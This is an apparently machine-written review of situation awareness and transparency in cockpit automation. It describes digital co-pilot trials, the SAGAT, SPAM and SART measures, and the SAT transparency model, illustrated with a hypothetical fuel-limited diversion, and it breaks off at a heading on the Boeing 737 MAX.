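# Situation awareness and transparency in aviation: how explanations from automated systems affect perceived intelligence and trust

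## Cockpit automation and the new digital assistants

Situation awareness (SA) means perceiving what matters in a changing situation, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Pilots of modern aircraft get much of their SA from the displays of automated systems, which fly the aircraft, compute its route and raise alarms. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, transparency means how far a system's interface lets the operator see its state, reasoning, predictions and limits while it works. Researchers study whether more transparency improves SA and how much effort it demands from the operator. They also study whether an explanation or a human-sounding voice makes a system seem more intelligent than it is, which may lead pilots to trust it more than its reliability (how often it is right) warrants. These questions matter more now that developers are testing assistants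 that recommend what a crew should do next.

### What the present systems do and show

The pilot selects a mode and a target value, such as a climb to 10,000 feet, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach or hold that target, usually while an autothrottle sets engine power. A narrow strip of abbreviations at the top of the main flight display shows which modes are active and which will take over next. It does not show why a mode changed, so the pilot has to work that out from training.

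The flight management system works on a longer timescale. Before departure, the crew enter the route, the aircraft's weight, the fuel and the forecast winds. The system uses these to compute a path, guide the autopilot along it, and predict the time and remaining fuel at each point. It shows the crew a map and pages of figures. Its predictions are only as accurate as the winds and weights entered. The predicted fuel at the destination normally appears as a single number with no margin of error.

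Alerting systems compare measurements with thresholds. If oil pressure drops too low, an amber or red message appears, depending on urgency, often with a sound, and many airliners show the matching checklist beside it. Separate equipment warns of rising terrain, or tracks nearby aircraft and commands a climb or descent to avoid a collision. The quality of alerting systems varies with the age of their design. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), the work programme of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), contains a new task to bring the alerting systems of large aeroplanes already in service as close as possible to the current certification standard.

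All of this automation is rule-based. Engineers wrote the rules, the same inputs produce the same output, and a pilot who has learned the rules can in principle work out the cause of what the display shows. In practice, the modes interact in ways that surprise crews, but they can find the explanation in the manual.

### Out of the loop

Automation turns much of the pilot's job from flying into monitoring, and people are bad at monitoring things that rarely go wrong. The result is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who only monitors loses track of the situation and is slow to take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

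Part of the reason is that a pilot flying by hand feels the result of every control movement and so keeps a running sense of how the aircraft is behaving, while a pilot watching the autopilot has to reconstruct this from instruments. The automation can also mask a fault by correcting for it. Suppose one engine slowly loses thrust in the cruise and the autopilot controls only the ailerons and elevators. The uneven thrust pulls the nose to one side, but the autopilot keeps the heading steady by gradually adding aileron. When it reaches the limit of its authority, it disconnects. The aircraft then rolls sharply, and the pilot must work out why before responding sensibly, which accounts for most of the delay in taking over.

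A sleeping pilot is further out of the loop than one who is watching the instruments. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), commissioned by EASA, examines flying with one pilot at the controls. It describes an experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator in which one pilot rested while the other flew. When the rest was cut short, the crews reported trouble working as a crew again, partly because the resting pilot had just woken and partly because that pilot had been out of the loop for so long. The experiment had few participants, and they had no set procedure for the handover briefing, so better procedures might remove some of the trouble.

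Developers usually offer new automation as a way to reduce workload, the mental effort that a task demands. The common measure is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The original version weights each rating by how often the person picks that item as the more important one in fifteen paired comparisons, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average. Both methods rely on the person's own judgement after the fact. A low score is ambiguous on its own, since a pilot who has lost track of the flight may report very little effort.

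### Assistants on trial

An autopilot carries out a pilot's decisions, whereas the assistants on trial in 2025 and 2026 help make them. Human-factors research calls such systems agents, meaning automated systems that assess a situation and recommend or take actions. One assistant may rank airports for a diversion. Another may follow radio or data messages from air traffic control and compare a clearance with what the crew have set. A third may answer questions from the aircraft's manuals using a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to generate text. *Digital assistant in Aviation*, a review of such systems for pilots and controllers, lists support for SA, support for decision-making, and management of mental load and stress among their main functions. Some of these systems also read the operator's physiological signals and adjust the level of automation to match.

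Some assistants still follow written rules. But when an output comes from a trained model, or from weighing many inputs at once, the pilot has no rule to look up and has to judge the recommendation in the moment, mainly from what the interface shows about the reasoning.

DLR, the German Aerospace Center, finished a four-year project called LOKI in 2026. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) describes the project's Intelligent Pilot Assistance System (IPAS) as a demonstrator that helps crews under time pressure choose another route or a suitable alternate airport. The team also studied what information pilots need to understand and assess its recommendations. The announcement gives no performance figure for IPAS, only for the project's digital air traffic controller. In simulations, human and digital controllers together handled up to 25 percent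 more traffic than the present maximum for a sector. The project concluded that trust depends not only on performance but also on clear information about what the AI can and cannot do, training, and a gradual introduction. This finding concerns what leads people to trust a system and does not establish whether the system is trustworthy.

An earlier DLR project tried a tablet app for choosing alternate airports. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *German Aerospace Center tests support systems for single- and two-pilot cockpits*, pilots in simulator tests found the app highly useful, and most of them said it helped them decide faster. Opinions collected after a session cannot establish whether the pilots made better decisions.

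DARWIN has gone further towards a real cockpit. Honeywell, DLR, the light-aircraft maker Pipistrel and the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol planned the project to run from June 2023 to May 2026 at a cost of about €5.2 million, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that manages European air traffic research. In May 2025, four test pilots tested its digital co-pilot on four flights in a four-seat Pipistrel Panthera near Gorizia, Italy. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes the scenarios. When a pilot acted drowsy, the system raised alerts in several stages and took over tasks. When a pilot acted incapacitated, it started an emergency automatic landing. When a passenger appeared to fall ill, it took on tasks such as suggesting a diversion or contacting air traffic control.

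DLR's *DARWIN*, a later project summary, claims that these flights confirmed lower workload and better SA, but gives no figures for either. The trial is good evidence that the system works in flight, but weak evidence of how it affects ordinary pilots who are actually falling asleep, because its four pilots were all professional testers acting out their symptoms. The consortium had a technical target, which the SESAR Joint Undertaking's project leaflet gives as technology readiness level 7, a demonstration in a real operational environment. The leaflet also outlines a path from small to large aeroplanes that runs to 2040.

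The assistant from Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School has a more modest role and has been tested in a larger trial. It runs on an iPad and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the checklists and manuals for passages relevant to the pilot's question and a language model writes an answer from them. Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two specially designed scenarios, once with the assistant and once without, so that each pilot's results could be compared across the two conditions. The team set out to measure workload, decision-making and the diagnosis of confusing system failures, and worked to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible answers with no basis in the manuals. In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results but had already built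 a new version that talks to pilots and has vision capabilities.

Beach quotes a member of the test team who said the flights showed which information the pilots chose to trust and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. Most announcements about cockpit AI report whether pilots liked a system. It is much harder, but more useful, to find out what pilots do with an answer that might be wrong.

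Pilots have tried the assistant from JARVIS, another European project, in a simulator, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. In September 2026, EASA named a cockpit tool called FOR-DEC AI as one of ten finalists, from 50 submissions, in a competition for aviation AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as software that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker and intends the crew to be able to trace the system's reasoning.

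### Why the number of pilots matters

European rules require two pilots on commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats and on all turbojets. Manufacturers have asked regulators to consider two alternatives. EASA defines extended minimum-crew operations as those in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests, and single-pilot operations as those with only one pilot from departure to arrival.

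An assistant in a two-pilot cockpit gives a third opinion. If it replaces the second pilot, nobody else is left to notice when the remaining pilot accepts a bad recommendation. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a single-pilot airliner would have to replace the second pilot's checks, among other things, as well as keep the workload low enough for one person and cope with a pilot who collapses. A design that encourages too much trust would therefore do the most harm in a single-pilot cockpit, which depends most on the assistant.

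Plans for one-pilot cruise have slipped. In early 2023, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, Airbus and Dassault were pressing for the change and EASA was considering limited operations as early as 2027. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* then reported that no decision would come before the end of the decade. In 2025 Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate that one-pilot cruise would be as safe as flying with two pilots. In one simulation study, pilots had taken an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and the available sensors could not match a human co-pilot. Rutten and colleagues also found no adequate substitute for cross-checking. A system might check some predictable tasks, but the lone pilot would otherwise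 have to check his or her own work. Manufacturers had not shared the details of all the systems they have in mind, which limits the finding.

EASA accepted the conclusion and shifted its rulemaking to "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews. The technology would have to be shown to improve safety with two pilots before anyone used it to argue for smaller crews. EASA's 2026 plan now lists that work as on hold too. The pilots' union ALPA argues in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended. The union has an obvious interest in the matter, but DARWIN's stated aim supports its claim.

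Rules for the AI itself are moving faster. Ryan reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed public comments in March 2026. Under the 2026 plan, a decision on the general standards is expected in 2027.

On 28 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration announced an end to the exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two. *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (National Law Review, 2026) reports the agency's finding that, with one pilot aboard, these aircraft had accidents at about twice the rate of related Citations that come under the rules for smaller aeroplanes. Both groups had one pilot, so the comparison does not measure the value of a second. The agency also found missing and falsified training records. The findings mainly show that flying alone in an aircraft designed for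 two can be unsafe when training and oversight are weak.

### A diversion

A hypothetical flight illustrates these questions. An airliner with two pilots is nearing its destination when a disabled aircraft blocks the only runway. The airport closes, and nobody can tell the crew for how long. They have fuel for 80 minutes, including the 30-minute final reserve that a jet should still have when it lands. A crew that expects to land with less than this reserve must declare an emergency.

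Two alternates are within reach. Airport A is 20 minutes away, and landing there would leave 30 minutes of fuel above the reserve, but thunderstorms are forecast to arrive at about the same time as the aircraft. Airport B is 35 minutes away in clear weather, and landing there would leave 15 minutes above the reserve if the headwind is no stronger than forecast. If the crew fly to A and the storm gets there first, they can still go on to B, but that 30-minute leg would use the whole margin above the reserve, and the abandoned approach would burn more fuel.

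Many crews work through such a choice with a method called FORDEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. On this flight, an assistant has done the first three steps within seconds and displays a recommendation to divert to Airport B. The recommendation may well be right, but that depends on how old the storm forecast is, what wind the software used for the leg to B, and whether B can take the aircraft. The display shows none of this. The crew can accept the recommendation, check it or reject it, but checking uses up some of their 15 minutes.

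## Situation awareness and how it is measured

The American engineer Mica Endsley published the standard model of situation awareness (SA) in 1995, and most work on cockpit displays still starts from it. Measuring SA has become a separate field of research, with more than three dozen tools. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, found that all 14 referred to Endsley's three-level definition, although researchers still disagree about what SA is.

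### Endsley's model

The model treats the three parts of SA as numbered levels. At level 1, perception, the crew in the diversion read the fuel figure, their position and the weather message for Airport A. At level 2, comprehension, they work out how little fuel margin they would have at Airport B. At level 3, projection, they foresee that a failed attempt at Airport A would use up that margin. Chen and colleagues later used the same three levels in their SAT model to classify what an automated agent discloses about itself.

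Which facts matter depends on the crew's goals. The crew did not need to consider a storm over Airport A until the runway closed, but now it determines where they can land. Goals direct attention, but new information can also change goals, as when an unexpected alarm makes a crew drop one goal and take up another. In *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the model as alternating between goal-driven and data-driven processing. They also point out that the levels need not occur in order. A pilot who understands that the storm is the problem will look for a newer forecast, so comprehension guides perception.

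SA also depends on mental models, a person's working knowledge of how something behaves. A pilot has a mental model of how wind affects fuel burn and another of what the autopilot does when the aircraft nears a selected altitude. These models let an experienced pilot forecast from a few cues without reasoning through every step, which matters because people can hold only a few items in mind at once.

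*A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) describes how pilots lose SA without noticing. The pilot's mental model drifts away from reality, but the pilot keeps fitting new events into it until something happens that doesn't fit. The pilot then has to rebuild the model quickly, if there is time. Suppose the crew assume that the assistant used the current wind when it actually used an old forecast. They might blame their late arrival at one waypoint on the routing and at the next on a speed restriction. They may have passed Airport A by the time the fuel figure rules out both explanations.

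In Endsley's model, SA informs a decision, which leads to an action that changes the situation. The model treats these separately because each can go wrong without the others. A crew who know nothing about the wind or the forecast can accept the recommendation and land safely at Airport B. Another crew might understand all the available information, choose Airport B for good reasons and still meet an unforecast headwind. People also make poor decisions with good information. *Some Aviation Error percentages in Situation Awareness from Endsley’s Article* (2019), a set of extracts, includes a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6 percent of cases involved a poor decision by a crew who seemed to have adequate SA.

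SA should therefore predict performance, but only loosely. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between the two. Skill may explain part of that association, since a good pilot is likely to be better both at knowing what is going on and at flying.

### Where pilots' awareness fails

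In 1996 Debra Jones and Endsley used the three levels to classify SA errors in reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots and controllers voluntarily send accounts of things that went wrong. About 76 percent of the errors were failures of perception, 20 percent of comprehension and 3 percent of projection.

The subdivisions of level 1 are more useful to a designer than the total. According to *Some Aviation Error percentages in Situation Awareness from Endsley’s Article*, the operator did not attend to available information in 35 percent of all SA errors. In another 8.4 percent, the operator took the information in and then forgot it, often after a distraction or interruption. In the remaining level 1 errors, about a third of all SA errors, the information was missing, hard to detect or misread. Missing information needs a new display, but that does little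 for a pilot who was already overlooking the existing displays, and may make matters worse by adding something else to look at.

These percentages are based on reports, which are a skewed sample of errors because pilots can only report the errors they notice. A pilot who wrongly expected the weather to hold, but never needed it to, has nothing to report, so the 3 percent for projection is probably too low. Errors of perception also tend to cause errors at higher levels. For example, a pilot who misreads the fuel gauge will misjudge how far the aircraft can go. For this reason alone, classifying errors by their origin will put many of them at level 1.

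The reports also predate assistants that rank alternates for a crew. If software gathers and combines the facts, fewer errors may begin with a pilot overlooking a gauge and more with a pilot misunderstanding what the software did. Data from the 1990s can't show how large any such shift would be.

### Freezing the simulator: SAGAT

Endsley's measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Before the experiment, researchers analyse the task to establish what a pilot needs to know at each level, and write questions to test that knowledge. While the pilot flies, they stop the simulator at an unpredictable moment and blank the displays. The pilot answers a set of questions from memory, then resumes the flight. The researchers compare the answers with the recorded state of the simulation or, where a question needs judgement, with the answers of experts who had full information.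 They repeat this at several points in the flight, with enough pilots to compare displays.

Suppose researchers run the diversion in a simulator and freeze it just after the assistant recommends Airport B. The storm forecast is two hours old. The assistant does not display the forecast's age, but the crew could find it in the weather message. The table gives six possible queries and an invented pilot's answers.

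| Level | Query | Correct answer | Pilot's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many minutes of fuel do you have? | 80 (75 to 85 accepted) | 80 | 1 |
| 1 | How old is the storm forecast for Airport A? | 2 hours (within 30 minutes accepted) | "A few minutes" | 0 |
| 2 | At which alternate would you land with more fuel? | Airport A | Airport A | 1 |
| 2 | How long could you wait before leaving for Airport B and still land with the final reserve? | 15 minutes (12 to 18 accepted) | 45 minutes | 0 |
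| 3 | Will you reach Airport A well before the storm, at about the same time or well after it? | About the same time | About the same time | 1 |
| 3 | If the storm closes Airport A on your arrival and you go on to Airport B, how much fuel above the reserve will you land with? | None | 30 minutes | 0 |

The pilot answers three of the six queries correctly, one at each level. The flight management system predicts 45 minutes of fuel on landing at Airport B, and the pilot has read all of it as spare, including the final reserve. Both wrong fuel answers are therefore about 30 minutes too high. The misunderstanding at level 2 has also caused the error at level 3, and a designer could address this by displaying the margin above the reserve. An average over all six queries would hide this link, which is why Endsley recommends analysing SAGAT by level or by query.

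The most common complaint about SAGAT is that it tests memory. A pilot in a real cockpit can look at the fuel gauge again, but SAGAT blanks the displays. Nguyen and colleagues add that failing to recall a minor detail does not necessarily mean poor SA. SAGAT also requires pausing the flight, which is only possible in a simulator, so trials such as the DARWIN flights would have to use another measure.

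### Asking during the flight: SPAM

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic controllers, the simulation keeps running and the displays stay on. A signal tells the pilot that a question is waiting, and the pilot accepts it when ready, hears it and answers. Researchers measure workload by how long the pilot takes to accept the question, since a busy pilot will put it off, and SA by how long the pilot takes to answer correctly after hearing it.

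SPAM is based on the idea that a pilot need not remember every fact. A pilot who knows the fuel state answers at once, one who knows which page shows it answers a few seconds later, and one who has lost track of the flight has to search for it. The pilot in the example might open the weather message when asked about the age of the forecast and answer correctly after 20 seconds. The same pilot scored zero on that query under SAGAT. SPAM seems the fairer test here because real crews can look things up, provided that the pilot would have thought to look without being asked.

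A serious weakness of questioning pilots during a scenario is that the questions can change their situation awareness (SA). A question about the age of a weather forecast, for example, can alert the pilot that its age matters, and the pilot may fly the rest of the scenario better as a result. If pilots can choose when to answer, they will tend to do so in quiet moments, when their SA is likely to be at its best. Researchers most want to know what the crew understand during the busiest minute of a diversion, when a sensible pilot will ignore the question.

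### Asking pilots to rate themselves: SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Salmon et al. credit to Taylor in 1990, asks for no facts about the flight. After it ends, pilots rate ten items from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation: how unstable, complex and variable it was. Four concern the attention the pilot could supply: alertness, concentration, how widely the pilot spread that attention and how much mental capacity was left over. The last three concern understanding: the quantity and quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The researchers add up each group and combine the sums:

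SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

The score ranges from −14 to 46. Collecting it takes almost no effort, does not interrupt the task and is possible in a real aircraft.

Suppose the invented pilot flies the diversion twice, first without the assistant and then with it, in two versions that differ only in their details. Without the assistant, the pilot rates demand at 16, supply at 17 and understanding at 11, which gives a score of 11 − (16 − 17) = 12. With it, the situation feels simpler because the software has sorted the facts and ranked the airports, so demand falls to 11 and supply rises to 19. The tidy display also seems to cover everything, so the rating for understanding rises to 16, and the score rises to 16 − (11 − 19) = 24. But the pilot still does not know how old the forecast is and counts the reserve as spare fuel, and the SAGAT score is three out of six on both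 flights.

One reason the scores differ in this example is that the formula gives a higher score when demand falls, even if the pilot has learned nothing. Workload and SA are related but different. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that SA fell by about 20 percent as workload increased when people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. But lower workload does not necessarily improve SA, because a pilot with little to do may be out of the loop. A score that combines the two cannot distinguish an assistant that informs the crew from one that only makes the flight feel easier.

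People also cannot report a gap they do not know about. The pilot who thought the forecast was a few minutes old has no reason to give the quality of the information a low rating. Nguyen and colleagues add that memory distorts ratings in two ways. People who did well in a trial tend to rate their SA as good, and they forget the periods when it was poor. A safe landing at Airport B would probably raise the pilot's rating even if the pilot never understood the margin.

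*Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises Endsley's 2020 comparison of self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM scores from the same studies. A few studies found moderate correlations between SART self-ratings and these scores, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley concluded that self-ratings reflect people's confidence in their SA, and their workload, more than SA itself. Confidence is still worth measuring because a confident pilot is less likely to check a recommendation, but it is misleading for a developer to report it as better awareness. The DARWIN summary's claim of improved SA, for instance, is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of measure was used.

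Other methods don't solve the problem either. Eye trackers record where a pilot looks, but a pilot can look at a gauge without taking it in. Expert observers can rate a crew's SA in a real aircraft, but they have to infer it from behaviour, which reveals little about how much a quiet pilot knows.

### How SAGAT and SPAM compare

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared how the two techniques had performed in past studies. Its main test was sensitivity, meaning how often a measure detected a difference when researchers changed something that theory predicts should affect SA, such as the display, the automation or the operators' expertise.

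| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the measure detected the expected difference | 85.5% of 152 | 64% |
| Same, counting only the 64 SAGAT studies that followed the intended procedure | 94% | – |
| Studies reporting harm to performance or workload, among those that checked | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

The intended SAGAT procedure was to freeze the scenario, analyse the results by level or query, and test enough people. Many of the other studies asked questions only at the end, froze the simulator just once or twice, or added all the answers into one score. Endsley also found that both SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance. She found no support for the claim that SAGAT scores depend on working memory, but SPAM scores correlated with workload in some studies.

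The result for intrusion is surprising because researchers designed SPAM partly to avoid interrupting people. A likely reason is that a freeze lets the pilot resume the task where it stopped, whereas the pilot must answer a SPAM question while the aircraft keeps moving. However, some of the reviews in *Measuring Situation Awareness* warned that freezes may alter SA or hurt performance, and the 11 studies that checked for harm are a small share of those that used SAGAT.

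Several problems weaken the sensitivity figures somewhat. A study counts as a success for the measure if it found the difference the researchers expected, but a new display may have had no effect on SA, in which case a good measure should have found no difference. Journals are also more likely to publish positive results. The two percentages come from different sets of studies, so some of the gap between them may reflect what those studies tested. Endsley invented SAGAT, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat her count, though her role is not grounds for rejecting it. The reviews collected in 2026 contain little evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results (its statistical reliability) and none for SPAM.

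Even so, SAGAT has much more evidence behind it than its competitors, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* concludes that it may be the best current practice. If a cockpit assistant improves SAGAT scores, analysed by query, that is decent evidence that pilots know more, while a gain on SART alone is evidence that they feel better informed.

### Is the concept circular?

Some researchers object to the concept of SA itself, not only to how it is measured. John Flach warned in 1995 that SA invites circular explanation. For example, an investigator might say that a crew flew into a hillside because they had lost SA, then cite the crash as evidence that they had lost it. In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader criticism, calling SA a folk model, a familiar idea presented as science. They argued that it replaces one large label ("human error") with another without describing any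 mechanism that could be shown wrong. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who had studied how pilots misunderstand autopilot modes, described SA in 1995 as "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities".

Endsley replied in 2015 that researchers can measure SA directly and separately from performance, so they do not have to infer it from the outcome. Her model also names the processes that build SA, including attention, working memory and mental models, and makes predictions about them. On her account, when a crew is found to have had poor SA, researchers should look for the cause in the display, the training or the workload.

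The reply to Flach's objection works for experiments. In the simulated diversion, researchers score the pilot's answer about the fuel margin before anyone knows how the flight ends, and a pilot who answers wrongly may still land safely. SA is therefore measured independently of the outcome. The objection still applies to accident reports that give "loss of SA" as a cause, because the investigators have little evidence beyond what the crew did. It applies partly to the classification of incident reports. Jones and Endsley also worked backwards from events that had gone wrong, but "the altitude was on the display and the pilot did not look at it" is a much more specific claim than "the crew lost SA", and other evidence could contradict it.

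Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about labels is also partly right. A low SA score explains very little about why pilots performed badly. A specific mistake, such as taking the predicted fuel on landing for spare fuel, explains a good deal and can be described without the term SA. The overall score is useful for comparing displays, but explaining performance requires the answers to individual queries.

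Another difficulty is whose awareness the score describes. Nguyen and colleagues observe that models of individual SA require a true answer to mark responses against and an expert standard of what a person ought to know. The fuel on board has a true value, but whether the crew ought to know what wind the assistant used is a matter of opinion, which the researchers settle when they write the queries. Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed in 2006 that SA belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, in which each part has the information it needs and passes on the rest. In their view, it isn't a problem if the software has the wind figure and the crew don't, as long as the crew get it when they need it. With 15 minutes of spare fuel, whether they get it in time depends on how many pages they have to search.

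## Transparency and explanation

Transparency is a property of the interface, whereas an explanation is a statement of why a system gave a particular output. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, but a display that always shows the age of the storm forecast makes the diversion assistant more transparent without explaining its recommendations. A message that the assistant ranked Airport B first because of storms at Airport A is an explanation, and it makes the assistant more transparent only if the crew get it in time to use it.

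In 2023 Endsley distinguished transparency from explanation by what each does for the operator. According to *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, SKYbrary's summary of her webinar on the subject, situation awareness requires transparency about what the system is doing now and what it will do next. Explanation mainly covers what the system has already done, and its main use is to build mental models.

If a crew ask after landing why the assistant preferred Airport B, they may learn that it gives a lot of weight to forecast storms. On later flights, they will then have some idea of what the assistant is likely to recommend and when to doubt it. During the diversion, a line giving the fuel margin would be more useful, because that explanation would take time to read.

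The boundary between transparency and explanation is not sharp. A reason displayed beside a recommendation refers to a calculation that has already finished, yet the crew need it to decide what to do next. Still, the distinction suggests that researchers should test whether a transparent display improves pilots' answers to questions about the situation when the simulator is paused, and whether an explanation helps them predict what the system will do in an unfamiliar case. These predictions can go out of date if the system learns from data, because retraining may change its behavior while pilots keep their old mental model of it.

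### The SAT model

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model in 2014. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018), a review of research on robots that share control with people, describes the model's three levels. At level 1, the agent discloses its current state, goals, plans and progress. At level 2, it discloses its limitations and the reasoning behind its behaviour. At level 3, it discloses its predictions, including how likely it is to succeed or fail based on its past performance.

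The table applies the levels to the diversion. The forecast is two hours old, as in the simulated version of the flight, and the figures for the wind error and the storm's probability are invented.

| SAT level | What the crew learn about the agent | What the display might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing | Recommends Airport B, 35 minutes away. Goal: land with at least the 30-minute final reserve. Two airports compared. |
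| 2 | Why | Storm forecast to reach Airport A at about the time of arrival. Continuing from A to B would use all the fuel above the reserve. Storm forecast is 2 hours old. Runway condition at B not checked. |
| 3 | What to expect, and how uncertain it is | Landing at B with 15 minutes above the reserve, or 11 minutes if the headwind is 40 knots stronger than forecast. Chance that the storm closes A before arrival: 40 to 70 percent. |

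With level 1 alone, the crew can either follow the recommendation or work out the reasons themselves. With level 2, they can check the forecast behind the recommendation by asking for a newer one.

Level 3 helps the crew decide whether a check is worth the time. At an average ground speed of 420 knots, the 35-minute leg to Airport B covers 245 nautical miles. With 40 knots more headwind, it would take just under 39 minutes. A crew who took five minutes to find out which wind the assistant had used would burn more fuel in that time than the wind error would add. They would do better to ask about the storm and the runway.

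These predictions are only useful if they are accurate. If the assistant gives a 90 percent chance to events that happen 60 percent of the time, the crew may be worse off than with no figure. Diversions are rare, so a new assistant will have few past predictions from which to estimate its errors.

Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, note that the SAT model also does not explicitly cover how automation makes decisions internally, which operators may want to know when the automation fails or behaves unexpectedly. In the diversion, the crew may know of a third suitable airport that is missing from the list. They could not tell from the software's reasons for preferring B to A whether it rejected the third airport for a good reason or does not have it in its database.

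Zou and Borst write that people's needs vary with their preferences, expertise and situation, citing Chen and colleagues' 2018 update of the model among other work. Chen and colleagues do not hold that every situation needs all three levels. The European project ARTIMATION found an example in air traffic control, where its researchers showed controllers three versions of a tool that proposes how to keep aircraft apart. One gave only the solution, another added a map of the paths the algorithm had explored, and the third previewed the solution step by step and explained the alternatives.

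The controllers preferred the version that showed only the solution because they work under time pressure. They thought the additional information would be useful in training, but in real operations they wanted it hidden by default and available if needed. This fits Endsley's view that explanations mainly build mental models. However, these preferences do not establish that controllers would catch more of the tool's mistakes with the simplest version.

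Zou and Borst surveyed air traffic controllers and drone experts about displays for a future system that manages drone traffic near airports. The participants considered transparency essential, especially when the automation fails. In normal operations, they generally preferred to see what the automation was doing with the traffic rather than how it worked internally. A display could show more information during failures, but only those the software detects. The crew must notice other failures from the ordinary display.

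### Knowing the agent and knowing the flight

The SAT model mostly concerns what the operator knows about the agent, which Endsley calls agent SA. Endsley distinguishes this from taskwork SA, which concerns the job itself, and teamwork SA, which concerns how the people and the system are working together. In the diversion, taskwork SA includes the fuel, the weather and the runways. Agent SA includes which forecast the assistant used. Teamwork SA includes whether the assistant has already asked air traffic control for a new route or left this to the pilots.

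To judge the assistant's recommendation, a crew need to know about both the storm and how the assistant assessed it. If they read that the storm will reach Airport A at about the time they do, they know what the assistant calculated from a two-hour-old forecast, but the aircraft's weather radar may show that the storm has already passed. Another crew might know from the radar exactly where the storm is without realising that the assistant didn't use the radar picture.

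Researchers need to report which kind of situation awareness (SA) they measured. The question "Why did the assistant recommend Airport B?" tests agent SA, and a display that prints the reason will almost certainly raise the score. The same display might lower taskwork SA if pilots read it when they would otherwise be watching the fuel or the weather.

In ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1992, the display shows the limits that physics and rules place on any solution, whether the operator or the automation proposes it. Zou and Borst give the example of a drone's remaining endurance. A designer can show it as a battery icon or as the area on the map within which the drone can still manoeuvre. The area is more useful for planning a route because the operator can see at once whether a path stays inside it.

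A cockpit map could likewise shade every place the aircraft can reach with its final reserve fuel unused. Airport B would lie inside the shaded area. If the crew tried Airport A first, the area would shrink as they flew, and by the time they reached A, Airport B would be on its edge. The crew could then check the fuel part of the recommendation without knowing how the software reached it. The shaded area would still depend on the forecast wind. The storm is harder to draw because nobody knows exactly when it will arrive.

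### What the machine reveals about the pilot

Some assistants also monitor the crew. In 2013, Joseph Lyons, a researcher at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposed two terms for transparency that account for this monitoring. Robot-to-human transparency concerns what a machine reveals about itself, such as its purpose and how it makes decisions. Robot-of-human transparency concerns the machine's awareness of the person, including what it has detected about their state or inferred about their intentions. Alonso and de la Puente found that few authors use the second term, although interest in monitoring drivers and pilots is growing.

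DARWIN's digital co-pilot took over tasks when a pilot appeared drowsy. Such a system might wrongly classify a pilot as drowsy for looking down at a chart for a long time. If the display shows this classification, the pilot can correct it. Otherwise, the pilot sees only that the system has started to take over and has to guess why.

An assistant that shortens its messages when it detects high workload could cause similar confusion. The pilot may take a shorter message to mean there is less to consider. A small sign that the software has left out details would prevent this.

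### Seeing into a system, or not noticing it

"Transparent" also has a nearly opposite meaning in engineering. Alonso and de la Puente describe its use for exoskeletons, powered frames that a person wears. An exoskeleton is transparent if it follows the wearer's movements without noticeable resistance. Engineers who build remotely controlled robots use the word in the same way. Ideally, the operator feels the distant object and not the equipment in between. Zou and Borst use "seeing-into" transparency for the kind that lets an operator inspect the automation.

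Both kinds are useful in an aircraft. Pilots don't want to think about the flight-control computers each time they move the controls. But if pilots don't notice a system when it works properly, they may not recognise it when it fails.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

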